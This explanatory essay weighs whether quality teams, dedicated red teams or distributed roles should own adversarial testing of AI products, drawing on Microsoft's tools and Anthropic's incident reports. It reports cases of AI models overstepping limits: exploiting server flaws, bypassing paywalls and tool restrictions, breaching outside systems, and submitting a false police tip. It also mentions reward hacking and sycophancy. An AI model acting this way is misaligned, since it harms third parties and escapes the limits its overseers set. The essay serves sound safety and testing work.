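# Who should own adversarial thinking about AI products: quality teams, dedicated red teams or distributed roles

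## What it means to own adversarial thinking about an AI product

Adversarial thinking means deliberately looking for ways a product could fail or cause harm, instead of confirming that it works. Safety engineers and computer-security specialists have practised it for decades. Companies that ship AI products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that act on the web for users, now need it too, but they disagree about whose job it is. A person or team owns the work if they are accountable for the failures that get through and had the time and authority to look for them beforehand.

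### Why AI products need more of it than ordinary software

A payroll program given the same hours and tax code will produce the same payslip each time. Its testers can write down what the program must do, run each case and compare the result with the requirement. This method works well for most ordinary software, though there are exceptions, such as bugs that appear only under heavy load.

Language models, the programs behind most current AI products, do the same task slightly differently each time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, therefore runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, as Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of one of the company's reports. Repetition gives a reliable average and catches rare behaviour. If a bad behaviour turns up in one run out of a thousand, a tester who runs the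 task ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A thousand runs raise the chance to 63%, and about three thousand raise it to 95%. If a million people each use the product for that task once, roughly a thousand will encounter the behaviour.

Testers also cannot list every possible input. A payroll form accepts a number in a box, while a chatbot accepts any text in any language, and an agent also takes in whatever is on the pages it opens. Testing covers only a small part of that range. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), a critical review of how companies search for failures in AI systems, points out that most of this testing is still done in English.

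Written requirements also leave gaps, because developers train much of a model's behaviour by reinforcement learning instead of writing it line by line. The model attempts tasks, and an automatic score rewards some of the results. The training environments have flaws, so a model sometimes earns a reward for exploiting a loophole or getting round a restriction, which researchers call reward hacking. It may carry the habit into other tasks. According to Park, Anthropic screens for reward hacking during training but still depends on later tests to learn how a model behaves in settings unlike the ones it trained in. Someone writing requirements for an agent is much less likely to forbid it from sending invented evidence to a murder investigation than to require it to fill in forms correctly.

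### Misuse and unintended behaviour

That last example is real, and it involved no attacker. Misuse is harm caused by a user who sets out to make the product do something it should not. Unintended behaviour is anything an AI product does that its makers did not want, whether or not someone provoked it. The two overlap when, for example, a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to commit fraud. A translation tool that translates a scam letter is working as designed, so that is misuse alone. An agent can also do damage while carrying out a harmless request from a well-meaning user, which is unintended behaviour without misuse.

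Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers cases of this last kind. The company sorted them into four categories: Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. The cases described in detail arose during ordinary web search, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. The company attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

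The police tip belongs to the second category. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to have seen someone matching the description in the area, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

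The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic seems to have taken most of that time to notice the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it more than two months after Claude sent it. If this second-hand account is right, Anthropic told the police less than three weeks after the discovery.

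Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact, which is fair for this one, given the spam folder. The case matters more for the kind of testing that would have caught it. A tester who checked whether Claude would help a malicious user lie to the police could have got a refusal every time and learned nothing about this failure. To catch it, someone had to ask what would happen if one of the random pages had a real form on it. Park reports that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the test instructions had spelled out the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. The company adds that real users give ambiguous instructions every day, so clearer tests would not remove the problem from the product.

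### Red teaming, quality testing and evaluation

Red teaming is the best-known form of adversarial thinking. Majumdar and colleagues trace its name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the American government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The method was later used to challenge one's own side's assumptions as well. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which Israeli analysts had failed to foresee, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The Pentagon created formal red teams after the attacks of September 2001.

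Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s companies hired similar groups, called tiger teams. Few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise.

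In AI, "red teaming" now has a narrow meaning and a broad one. The narrow one is structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. Majumdar and colleagues consider this too narrow and see red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that should begin before anyone builds the product and cover the people, incentives and other software around the model. The choice of meaning partly determines who can do the work. A few technical specialists can search a model for flaws, but judging whether a product conflicts with a regulation, or how it will affect the people who rely on it, requires lawyers, policy staff and people who know the field in which customers will use it.

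A quality team checks whether a release meets its stated requirements, and a good result is a list of passes. Red teamers start from a harm and work back towards a way of producing it, hoping to find a failure that nobody had written down. The two kinds of work overlap in practice. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to be much more than testing, but they still liken it to acceptance testing, the check a software product goes through before its customer takes delivery. And once a red team has documented a failure, repeating the test that exposed it is ordinary quality work.

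In the AI industry, evaluation means running a model on a fixed set of tasks and scoring the results. A set that many developers use to compare their models is called a benchmark. A benchmark score shows how well a model does on average at the tasks somebody thought to include, but it can hide a failure. In one of Anthropic's cases, a scientific analysis depended on a public tool hosted by a university. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, could not use the tool normally, so it exploited a flaw in the server's software to get its calculation done. A scorer who looks only at the final answer has no reason to mark such a run down.

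Even so, most of the October cases came out of evaluations. Anthropic's staff found them by going back through transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did in each run. The same runs could be used both to score the model and to list its failures. A company that already runs evaluations has much of the material it needs for adversarial work, provided somebody has the job of reading the transcripts to look for failures.

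### Five duties

Owning adversarial thinking covers at least five separate duties. The right-hand column of the table shows what each duty would involve in a case like the Philadelphia one. It does not describe how Anthropic divides the work among its staff.

| Duty | What the holder does | In a case like the police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining failures | Thinks of things the product could do that nobody wants | Asks what happens if a random page has a real form on it |
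| Testing for them | Tries the product and studies what it did | Runs the task many times and reads the transcripts for actions on outside websites |
| Deciding whether a finding blocks release | Weighs the possible harm against the cost of delay | Rules on whether the model may go on using the live internet |
| Getting it fixed | Finds an engineer, the hours and a remedy | Has someone rewrite the instructions, change the training, or both |
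| Checking that it stays fixed | Repeats the test at every release | Reruns the task on each new model |

A finding is a documented failure that someone must fix, accept or dispute. A regression test checks at every release that a known failure has not come back. Regression testing matters more for AI products than for most software, because a new version of the underlying model can change behaviour that no engineer on the product team has touched.

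A company can leave some of the five duties unassigned. Suppose a retailer builds a chatbot that can grant refunds, and pays an outside firm for a two-week operation, meaning one bounded red-team project from planning to report. The firm imagines failures, tests for them and delivers thirty findings. Nobody has been assigned to decide which findings matter, so the decision falls to the product manager, who has a launch date to meet and the most to lose from a delay. Engineers fix the dozen that are easy. Three months later the retailer's supplier replaces the underlying model, and nobody reruns the tests, because the firm's contract has ended and the quality team never received the findings in a form it could use. The retailer can truthfully tell its customers that it red-teamed the product, even though it assigned only the first two duties.

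The retailer is invented, but the weakness is familiar to people in the field. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to track the problems they identify, rank them by risk, apply remedies and check that these have not caused new problems. Without these steps, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They also accept that an organisation need not act on every risk its red teamers raise. That is sensible, and it makes the third duty more important, because someone has to decide which risks the company will accept and take responsibility for the decision.

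Anthropic also had gaps over the summer. According to Park, the company began reviewing its transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection and later moving to tests that had one by design. The Philadelphia run took place that month, but by Mitchell's account nobody at the company noticed it until well into September. Running the tests and reading the records were in effect separate jobs, and the second lagged far behind the first. An earlier set of incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, began with a configuration error in an environment that an outside partner had set up. Claude reached the real internet from a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of three organisations without permission. When two companies share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked that the environment is properly isolated.

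Once Anthropic had the findings, it completed, or at least started, the later duties. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. This had serious drawbacks, because some web-search tests make little sense offline and developers compare their models by running them on the live web. Fortune reports that Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. The company has since extended the transcript review to lower-risk records and to its own staff's use of Claude.

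### Three ways to assign the duties

A company can give the work to its quality assurance (QA) team, which already tests each release against stated requirements. It can set up a dedicated red team, a standing group whose only job is to find failures in products that others build, such as Microsoft's AI Red Team. Or it can distribute the work, giving each discipline involved in the product (design, engineering, product management, legal, support) a defined part.

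Any of the three could in principle cover all five duties. They differ in how well they protect the people who carry out those duties, which depends on independence, release authority and resources. Independence is the distance between the testers and the colleagues who built the product and want it to ship. Release authority is the power to delay, change or stop a launch. Resources are money and, above all, protected time, meaning working hours that a manager may not reassign to other work. An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a red team with complete independence but no release authority may document a serious failure and be unable to stop the product from shipping with it a month later.

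## The case for giving the work to quality teams

Some testers and analysts think the quality team's job should expand to include looking for unintended behaviour in AI products. They argue that most costly failures reach customers who are using the product normally, and that any release can bring back an old failure. They therefore want the work to go to the people who already test every release and keep the records of past failures.

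### Ordinary use and repeated releases

*Who Owns AI Quality?* (2026), a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, recounts the often-cited case of Air Canada's support chatbot, which described a refund policy for bereaved travellers that did not exist. A tribunal made the airline honour it. The customer had asked about a fare and had not tried to trick the chatbot. The essay also mentions a case of misuse, in which a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a 2024 Tahoe for $1. Of the two cases, the one that began with an ordinary question led to a ruling against the company.

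Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) similarly reports that the most expensive safety failures its engineers see "almost always trace back to design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough". A product team might, for example, give its agent access to a tool without working through what could go wrong. The engineers have seen many failures, but they don't say how many, and nobody seems to have published a ranking of AI failures by cost. Their observation also supports giving the work to quality teams less strongly than advocates might like, because a design mistake is already expensive to undo by the time there is a release to test.

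The evidence is better for the claim that failures return. A product's behaviour can change when it gets a new underlying model, edited instructions or a new document to search. According to tianpan.co, companies where nobody owns the tests tend to write a set for the first version and then leave it alone. When something goes wrong a year later, the tests may not cover the behaviour. Keeping tests current is tedious, but quality teams already do it for ordinary software. Forrester's *Trustworthy AI Won't Scale Without A New Quality Playbook* argues that many companies make a mistake when they leave evaluations to the team that works on the model. It recommends that companies manage evaluations like any other test suite, with version numbers and a place in the release process.

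*Enterprise QA Teams Need Evals, Not Just Tests* is the fullest statement of the position. It translates the quality team's vocabulary into AI terms. Acceptance criteria become lines in a scoring rubric, the severity of a bug becomes a weight in the score, and the old bugs that testers rerun become a curated set of conversations. The team would advise on each release and state how uncertain its measurements are. The guide sets out a 90-day transition. In the first month, the team picks the riskiest tasks, writes rubrics and collects a starting set of cases. In the second, it adds real traffic and sets thresholds. In the third, it starts sampling live conversations and checking its automated scores against human ones. The plan is sensible, but the guide reports no results from a team that has followed it.

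Other advocates propose a smaller role for the quality team. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, would have the quality team run the tests and control the release gate while subject experts decide what a good answer is. For an AI legal assistant, the legal team would write the scoring guide. In Huge's *Why I Stopped Evaluating AI Quality Alone*, a tester describes a similar split, in which product managers enter the criteria and the quality team runs its stored scenarios against them. This smaller role is more believable because a tester can't be expected to know when a chatbot has misdescribed a pension rule. A central team that tries to write every test itself also becomes a bottleneck, as tianpan.co points out.

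### From a finding to a regression test

The quality team's claim is strongest in regression testing. Suppose one of the invented retailer's thirty findings is that its chatbot sometimes refunds goods returned after the 30-day limit if the customer mentions that the parcel arrived late. The engineers have a fix. Turning the finding into a regression test takes six steps, and two tools that Microsoft released as open source in 2026 automate parts of them. RAMPART runs safety tests on AI agents while engineers are still building them. ASSERT generates tests from a written description of how a product should behave.

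RAMPART comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. The company had noticed that lessons from red-team operations tended to stay in the reports, even though a weakness in one agent often turns up in others. RAMPART lets engineers store those lessons as tests they can run.

To reproduce the failure, a tester reruns the original conversation from its transcript with the same model version, instructions and customer record. One run without the failure proves little, so the tester runs it twenty times and counts the failures. Suppose the chatbot grants the late refund in six of the twenty. The failure rate for this kind of conversation is then around 30%, though twenty runs give only a rough estimate. The tester needs to do this before the engineers apply their fix, because otherwise nobody can tell whether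 the fix did anything.

**Defining acceptable behaviour.** "No refunds after 30 days" is too crude a rule. The retailer may allow exceptions for faulty goods, and a chatbot that refused every refund would pass. The definition has to cover both granting refunds wrongly and refusing them wrongly. RAMPART has two kinds of test for this, which Microsoft's *Overview* calls attacks and probes. An attack looks for something the agent must not do, and a probe looks for something it should do. Detectors establish only what the agent did, such as calling the refund tool, and the type of test determines whether that counts as a pass or a failure.

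ASSERT expands a written rule into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which developers and policy experts can correct before any test runs. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* reports a trial in which a travel-planning agent refused too much in 40% of cases and broke policy in 60%, across the same five scenarios. An engineer who saw only a combined score might have made the agent stricter and worsened the excessive refusals.

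**Writing varied inputs.** If the only test is the original conversation, engineers can pass it by patching that one phrasing. The tester therefore writes versions that differ in wording, language, length, price and number of days, and withholds some from the engineers. ASSERT can generate such cases across any dimensions the developer names, such as customer type or available tools. In Microsoft's own comparison with an in-house alternative, on five behaviours and three models, ASSERT's cases covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended range and produced about 1.5 times as many responses worth inspecting. These gains are useful but modest. Microsoft also found that coverage depends largely on the written description, so a vague rule produces vague tests.

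**Choosing a judge.** A few lines of code can check whether the chatbot called the refund tool on an order more than 30 days old. But code can't reliably tell whether the chatbot led a customer to expect a refund without issuing one, so a person or a second language model has to read the conversation. ASSERT uses a model, which gives a verdict, a reason, the rule it relied on and the deciding point in the conversation. In Microsoft's checks on more than ten kinds of behaviour, these judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80–90% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

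That sounds close to human performance, but the average can hide poor results on the subtle cases where a company most wants help. Microsoft warns that model judges can be unreliable when a policy distinction is fine or specialised. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company's own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in evaluations that use one AI system to assess another. A careful team would use code wherever a plain rule will do and a model judge for the rest, with people rereading a sample of the verdicts.

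RAMPART lets the tester choose how many times to run a test and what share of the runs must be safe. In Microsoft's documentation for the tool, *pytest Integration* gives the default as all of them, but the company's usual example is 80%. With ten runs and an 80% threshold, an agent that misbehaves 30% of the time will still pass the test in 38% of attempts. With three runs, the same threshold requires all three to be safe, because two out of three is only 67%.

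For the refund test, suppose the fix has cut the failure rate from 30% to 1%. The tester runs the test twenty times and requires at least eighteen good runs. If the old failure comes back in full, the test will miss it about 3.5% of the time, and it will wrongly fail a sound release about once in a thousand. Requiring twenty good runs would reduce the misses to less than 0.1% but fail a sound release 18% of the time, and engineers soon learn to ignore a test like that. For a late refund, eighteen is reasonable. If the failure were sending one customer's address to another, the stricter requirement would be worth the false alarms.

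RAMPART tests can run automatically whenever an engineer changes the code, and a failed test can block the change. The retailer also needs to run them when its supplier replaces the model. Someone also has to update the tests when the product changes. If the retailer extends its refund limit to 60 days, the old test will report correct refunds as failures.

None of this strictly requires a quality team. Microsoft designed RAMPART so that "engineers write the tests, engineers run them", and treat a failure like any other bug. Its coverage so far is developed mainly for attacks in which someone plants instructions in a document or email that the agent will read. A team worried about ordinary refunds would have to write much of its own test material. Advocates of quality teams reply that somebody has to look after the whole collection of tests. An engineer under deadline can lower a test's passing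 threshold to get a release through, and they argue that a quality team that keeps the records will at least notice.

### How many tests are enough

The refund test needs only twenty runs because the tester already knows what triggers the failure. Finding an unknown failure takes far more runs. If a product fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations all go well is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1−(1−p)ⁿ.

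| How often the product fails | Chance of seeing it in 300 tests | Chance of seeing it in 3,000 tests | Failures a month at one million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 conversations | 95% | Almost certain | 10,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | 1,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 100 |

The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure is roughly three divided by the failure's rate. The table can also be read in reverse. A team that runs 300 tests and sees no failures can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below one in a hundred. A product with a million conversations a month could still produce several thousand failures.

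Quality teams can find a failure with far fewer tests once somebody has told them where to look, as the refund failure shows. If one conversation in 300 concerns a late return of this kind, and the chatbot gets 30% of those wrong, the failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations. A tester who doesn't know about it needs about 3,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who does can write twenty conversations about late returns and be almost sure to see it.

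These figures hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose the testers write in full sentences, but the failure mostly occurs when a hurried customer pastes in three old emails and a tracking number. If that situation is half as common in the tests as in real use, the chance of seeing the failure in 3,000 tests falls from 95% to 78%. If the tests never include it, the chance is zero however many the team runs. Running 3,000 variations on ten templates also doesn't amount to 3,000 independent tests. Microsoft acknowledges that ASSERT's synthetic conversations can miss failures that appear only in live use. *Enterprise QA Teams Need Evals, Not Just Tests* recommends mixing in real traffic, support tickets and past incidents, which a quality team can usually access more easily than an outside tester.

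The judge must also detect the failure. If it catches 80% of real failures, the chance of finding the failure in 3,000 tests falls from 95% to about 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, those 3,000 tests will produce about 150 false alarms and, on average, three real failures. Someone has to read every flagged conversation to find the real failures, and a tired reader may well dismiss one.

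Live use provides a far larger sample than any test suite. At a million conversations a month, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will happen about 33 times a day, while a suite of 3,000 tests would be expected to produce it only three times. A quality team that reads complaints and samples real conversations can learn about the failure within days of release. Customers will already have encountered it by then, which may be acceptable if the failure is a late refund but not if it is dangerous medical advice.

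### Article 17 of the EU AI Act

European law gives some support to the case for quality teams. Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a documented quality management system. Providers are roughly the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Article 17 would not normally cover a shop's refund chatbot.

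The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen things that the quality management system must cover. They include procedures for testing before, during and after development, and how often the provider will carry them out. The provider must also manage risks, monitor the product once it is on the market, report serious incidents and keep records. Smaller companies may do all this on a smaller scale if they still meet the level of protection the Act requires.

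Two of the thirteen items directly concern who owns the work. One is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every item on the list. The retailer left a duty unassigned, which a provider that followed this framework properly could not do. The other item is "resource management, including security-of-supply related measures". VDE, a German engineering association, takes this to mean the provider must supply adequate staff and technical resources. That is a natural reading, but the article sets no number of people or hours, and a company could satisfy it on paper with a budget that its testers consider far too small.

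None of this applies yet. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, Article 17 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. The first supporting standard, EN 18286, is already out. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that published it, present it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as a practical framework for showing compliance with Article 17.

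Article 17, however, requires a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures and responsibilities, and does not mention a quality team. A provider could comply just as well by assigning its testing to a red team, or by dividing it among engineers, lawyers and support staff. The article is a good reason to write down who does what. It supports giving the work to the quality team only because, in many companies, that team's members are the ones who already know how to keep such records.

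### Failures that nobody wrote down

The main objection to giving quality teams the work is that they check stated requirements, and the failures that matter most, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, often violate requirements nobody thought to state.

Many testers consider this a caricature of their work. They practise exploratory testing, a term that dates from the 1980s, in which a tester investigates a product without a fixed script and uses each result to decide what to try next. On the refund chatbot, an exploratory tester might notice an oddly generous reply about a late parcel, try the same story on an older order, then ask in another language, and find a problem that the requirements didn't cover.

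Bolton and Bach (2025), two well-known teachers of testing, describe it in *What Are We Thinking in the Age of AI?* as learning about a product by "experiencing, exploring, and experimenting". Checking requirements is a small part of that. An earlier version of the talk, *What Are We Thinking In the Age of AI* (Bolton and Bach, 2024), gives testers the job of challenging supposed facts about a product's quality, including some assumptions that everyone else considers safe. That job is close to the definition of adversarial thinking. Both men also worked with AI before chatbots became popular. According to DevelopSense (2025), Bolton was working on a product with extensive machine learning in 2018, and Bach set an AI-based product as a class exercise in 2020.

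Other testers writing about AI products take the same view. *Enterprise QA Teams Need Evals, Not Just Tests* includes human-led probing for unsafe behaviour and odd agent actions among the quality team's regular duties. The tester Martin Hynie, in Ministry of Testing's *GenAI Wars episode 3*, urges colleagues to spend less effort on finding causes and more on probing systems that change daily. The software consultancy Scott Logic (2025) expects AI to take over most repetitive checks and leave human testers free to explore.

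So the objection is wrong about what quality testing can be, though it has more force as a claim about how quality teams actually spend their time. Most of the people making the reply teach testing, advise on it or sell tools for it. They describe good practice, but they don't report how many hours an ordinary quality team spends exploring an AI product, or how its findings compare with a red team's. A team that only checks the product's responses against a list of banned words isn't exploring. The time that automation saves may not go to exploration either, since a manager can use it to release more often or employ fewer testers.

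Exploratory testers also need some idea of where to look. Microsoft reports that the team behind MAI-Image-1, one of its image generators, reviewed the model for risks to children and found that a harmless request such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user had not mentioned. The team made its filters stricter and accepted that they would block some innocent requests. A good exploratory tester might have found the same problem, but only if they knew that unrequested children in generated pictures are a safety concern. Quality teams can learn this from specialists or borrow one for a week, but someone has to arrange it.

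The results of exploration are also harder to defend than a failed test. After a day with a product, a tester may feel that something is off but have no measurement to support it, which makes the concern easy for managers to overrule. OpenAI's managers did this in 2025 when they released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' unease. A quality team with a few more days before launch can make such a hunch more persuasive by measuring how often the product fails.

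## The case for a dedicated red team

Supporters of dedicated red teams consider the search for unknown failures a specialist skill. They accept that quality testers can do some of it, but say that people get good at it by doing it every week, which testers with release deadlines can't do. They also argue that a group that tests many products learns to recognise failures that a team working on one product has never seen.

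Exploration needs long stretches of time because each result suggests the next test. Suppose a tester notices on Monday that the refund chatbot answers differently when a customer mentions a bereavement. She spends Tuesday checking whether the refund changes as well as the tone, and by Thursday she knows which orders are at risk. If her manager instead moves her to a release on Tuesday morning, the company has only a note about an odd reply. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. Thirty minutes is seldom enough to follow up a suspicion, though it may be enough to confirm one.

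A red team that tests many products is more likely than a product team to have seen a given design flaw before, and it can then look for that flaw deliberately. If one AI product in twenty has a particular flaw, such as an agent that keeps a customer's permissions after the customer has logged out, a team that has built two products has about a 10% chance of having encountered it. A red team that has tested a hundred products has a 99% chance, or 92% if it overlooks the flaw half the time.

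Nobody seems to have published a comparison of whether a red team finds more failures per hour than a good quality team with the same freedom. The best evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own teams, and companies naturally focus on what their teams do well.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft's account of its dedicated red team is among the most detailed. The company set up its AI Red Team in 2018, building on earlier red-teaming work. The team first looked mainly for security weaknesses, but it now also covers what the company calls responsible AI, including risks such as dangerous or offensive content and harm to users' mental health. Microsoft describes the team as one of the first in the industry to cover both areas. By October 2024, it had tested more than 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations.

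Microsoft's red team works independently of the product teams and tests the systems the company considers riskiest. It carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). These covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI service and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of smaller models. In 2025 the number of operations rose to more than 100. These figures suggest that most of the team's experience with generative AI is recent, although the team itself is older.

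Tori Westerhoff, who leads the operations, calls the team an "indicator light" in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. The red team tells the product team that something is wrong. Other staff measure how often the failure happens, and the product's engineers and the company's platform-security staff fix it. So even this team, with its long list of operations, mainly imagines failures and tests for them, which are two of the five duties of adversarial thinking.

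A traditional security red team often works without telling the staff who run the system. Microsoft's team works openly with the engineers before launch, as Westerhoff explains in the AI Summit Series' *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025). The engineers tell the testers how they built the product, so the testers don't spend the first week finding out. The exercise is less realistic as a result, because the company learns little about whether its staff would notice a real attack. That seems a reasonable trade for a product that nobody outside the company has used yet.

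Westerhoff's testers play ordinary users as well as attackers. She trained in cognitive neuroscience and worked in national security strategy, and she says knowing how people recognise faces and fill in blind spots has given her ideas for testing AI models. A company that recruited only experienced hackers would probably not have thought of those tests.

### Scoping an operation

At the start of each operation, the team looks for the failure that would affect people most. Westerhoff says the team adapts its testing to the data and systems the product can reach, and to how much people trust the product. For example, testers should spend more of their fortnight on the invented retailer's chatbot if it can issue refunds as well as explain the refund policy. A wrong explanation misleads a customer, but a chatbot that issues refunds can pay out money all night before anyone looks at the accounts.

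The team describes its findings in a standard form that records who was using the product, what they did, which weakness this exposed and what harm could follow. The user may be an attacker or someone with no bad intentions. The table applies the form to the refund chatbot.

| What the team records | An honest customer | A dishonest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using the product | Someone whose parcel arrived late | Someone who wants refunds on goods they mean to keep |
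| What they do | Explains the delay and asks for help | Tells the same story about every order |
| The weakness | The chatbot treats a late parcel as a reason to ignore the 30-day limit | The chatbot also fails to check for earlier claims |
| The possible harm | The retailer pays one refund it doesn't owe | The retailer pays dozens, and other people copy the trick |

A standard form makes findings from different products easier to compare, which the team must do to learn from seeing so many products. It also reminds testers that an honest customer may cause the same failure by accident, which is easy to forget when their job is to imagine attackers.

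### Red teaming and benchmarking

The team's January 2025 white paper gives eight lessons from red teaming its first 100 products. One is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark covers only harms already defined, while a red team may have to define a harm before anybody can measure it.

Two of the team's cases show the difference. In one, the testers examined whether an advanced language model could be dangerously persuasive. In the other, they looked at how chatbots respond to people in distress. A list of banned words would not be enough to assess those responses. A chatbot could give a grieving user the correct helpline number in a tone that discourages them from calling, and a tester would have to recognise the problem before anyone could write a test for it.

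Anthropic takes a similar view of where red teaming fits. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare red-teaming results, quotes the company as calling red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. Both companies therefore expect somebody else, or the same people at a later stage, to quantify the findings. Westerhoff is more explicit about dividing the work among teams.

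The number of failures a red team finds is a poor measure of a product's safety. If a team reports twelve failures in one chatbot and three in another, the testers may have had more time with the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the team's make-up, its instructions and the model's access to tools can all change the results. It also warns that finding no problems doesn't show that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little time or access. A manager who is told that a red team found nothing serious should ask how long the team spent testing.

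*Comparison requires valid measurement* also cites a review of the 2023 DEF CON exercise and the wider literature, which concluded that red teaming can't properly assess harms that arise when people use AI in real social settings. A two-week operation is unlikely to show how talking to a chatbot every night for six months affects a lonely teenager. But this is a reason to monitor products after release in addition to red teaming them beforehand.

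Microsoft admits that its red team lacks some of the expertise it needs. The company announced a network of outside researchers in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026), saying that many of the riskiest failures call for specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own". It gave unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is recruiting specialists to join individual operations. The Alignment Research Group at New York University received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). If the other gifts were similar, the total was about $450,000, which is not much for a company of Microsoft's size.

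Microsoft reports in its 2026 transparency report that over the past year it also worked with ten outside firms on general red teaming and with eight firms and government institutes on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. This use of outside experts weakens the claim that a standing team can know enough about every product it tests. A more defensible claim is that its members know how to search for failures and when to call in a toxicologist or a native speaker of Tamil.

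### Whether the team belongs in the security department

A company that wants a red team still has to decide where to put it. Givre, in *Why Security Teams Should Own AI Red-Teaming*, argues that security staff already have the habit that is hardest to teach, asking how a system fails when someone tries to break it, and that they need only limited extra training in AI. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, calls it inadequate and possibly dangerous to hand AI risks to an existing security team. Neither is neutral, since Givre's company sells AI training to security staff and Peterson's sells specialised AI security products.

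Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, make a better case for the security department. They argue that an AI product consists of one or more models surrounded by a lot of ordinary software, and that attackers don't care which part they break. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming, in which each group missed the part of the product that the other knew how to test. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a system for weak points or exploiting its ordinary software.

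One of Microsoft's cases supports having a dedicated red team. While testing an AI application that processes video, the red team found a serious flaw in an outdated piece of ordinary video software. An attacker could have used this well-known kind of weakness to gain greater access to the system. A specialist who tested only the model's answers would have missed it.

Before an exercise, security teams also agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may touch, what they must avoid and whom they tell about a flaw. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to do the same. Such rules would have supplied the limits that Anthropic found missing from its test instructions last summer.

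Microsoft's incident record seems to support the same conclusion. In 2024 Microsoft found that every event serious enough to count as an AI incident involved someone deliberately trying to misuse a product or get past its security, rather than a malfunction or harmless use. This is the strongest evidence for a security-led team, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the most expensive failures begin with ordinary customers.

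This evidence is not enough to settle the whole decision, however. The figures cover one company in one year, before agents made up much of its business. Microsoft also learns of incidents partly through a reporting portal for security researchers, who go looking for attacks. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never realise it and is unlikely to know the portal exists, so the figures may undercount such cases.

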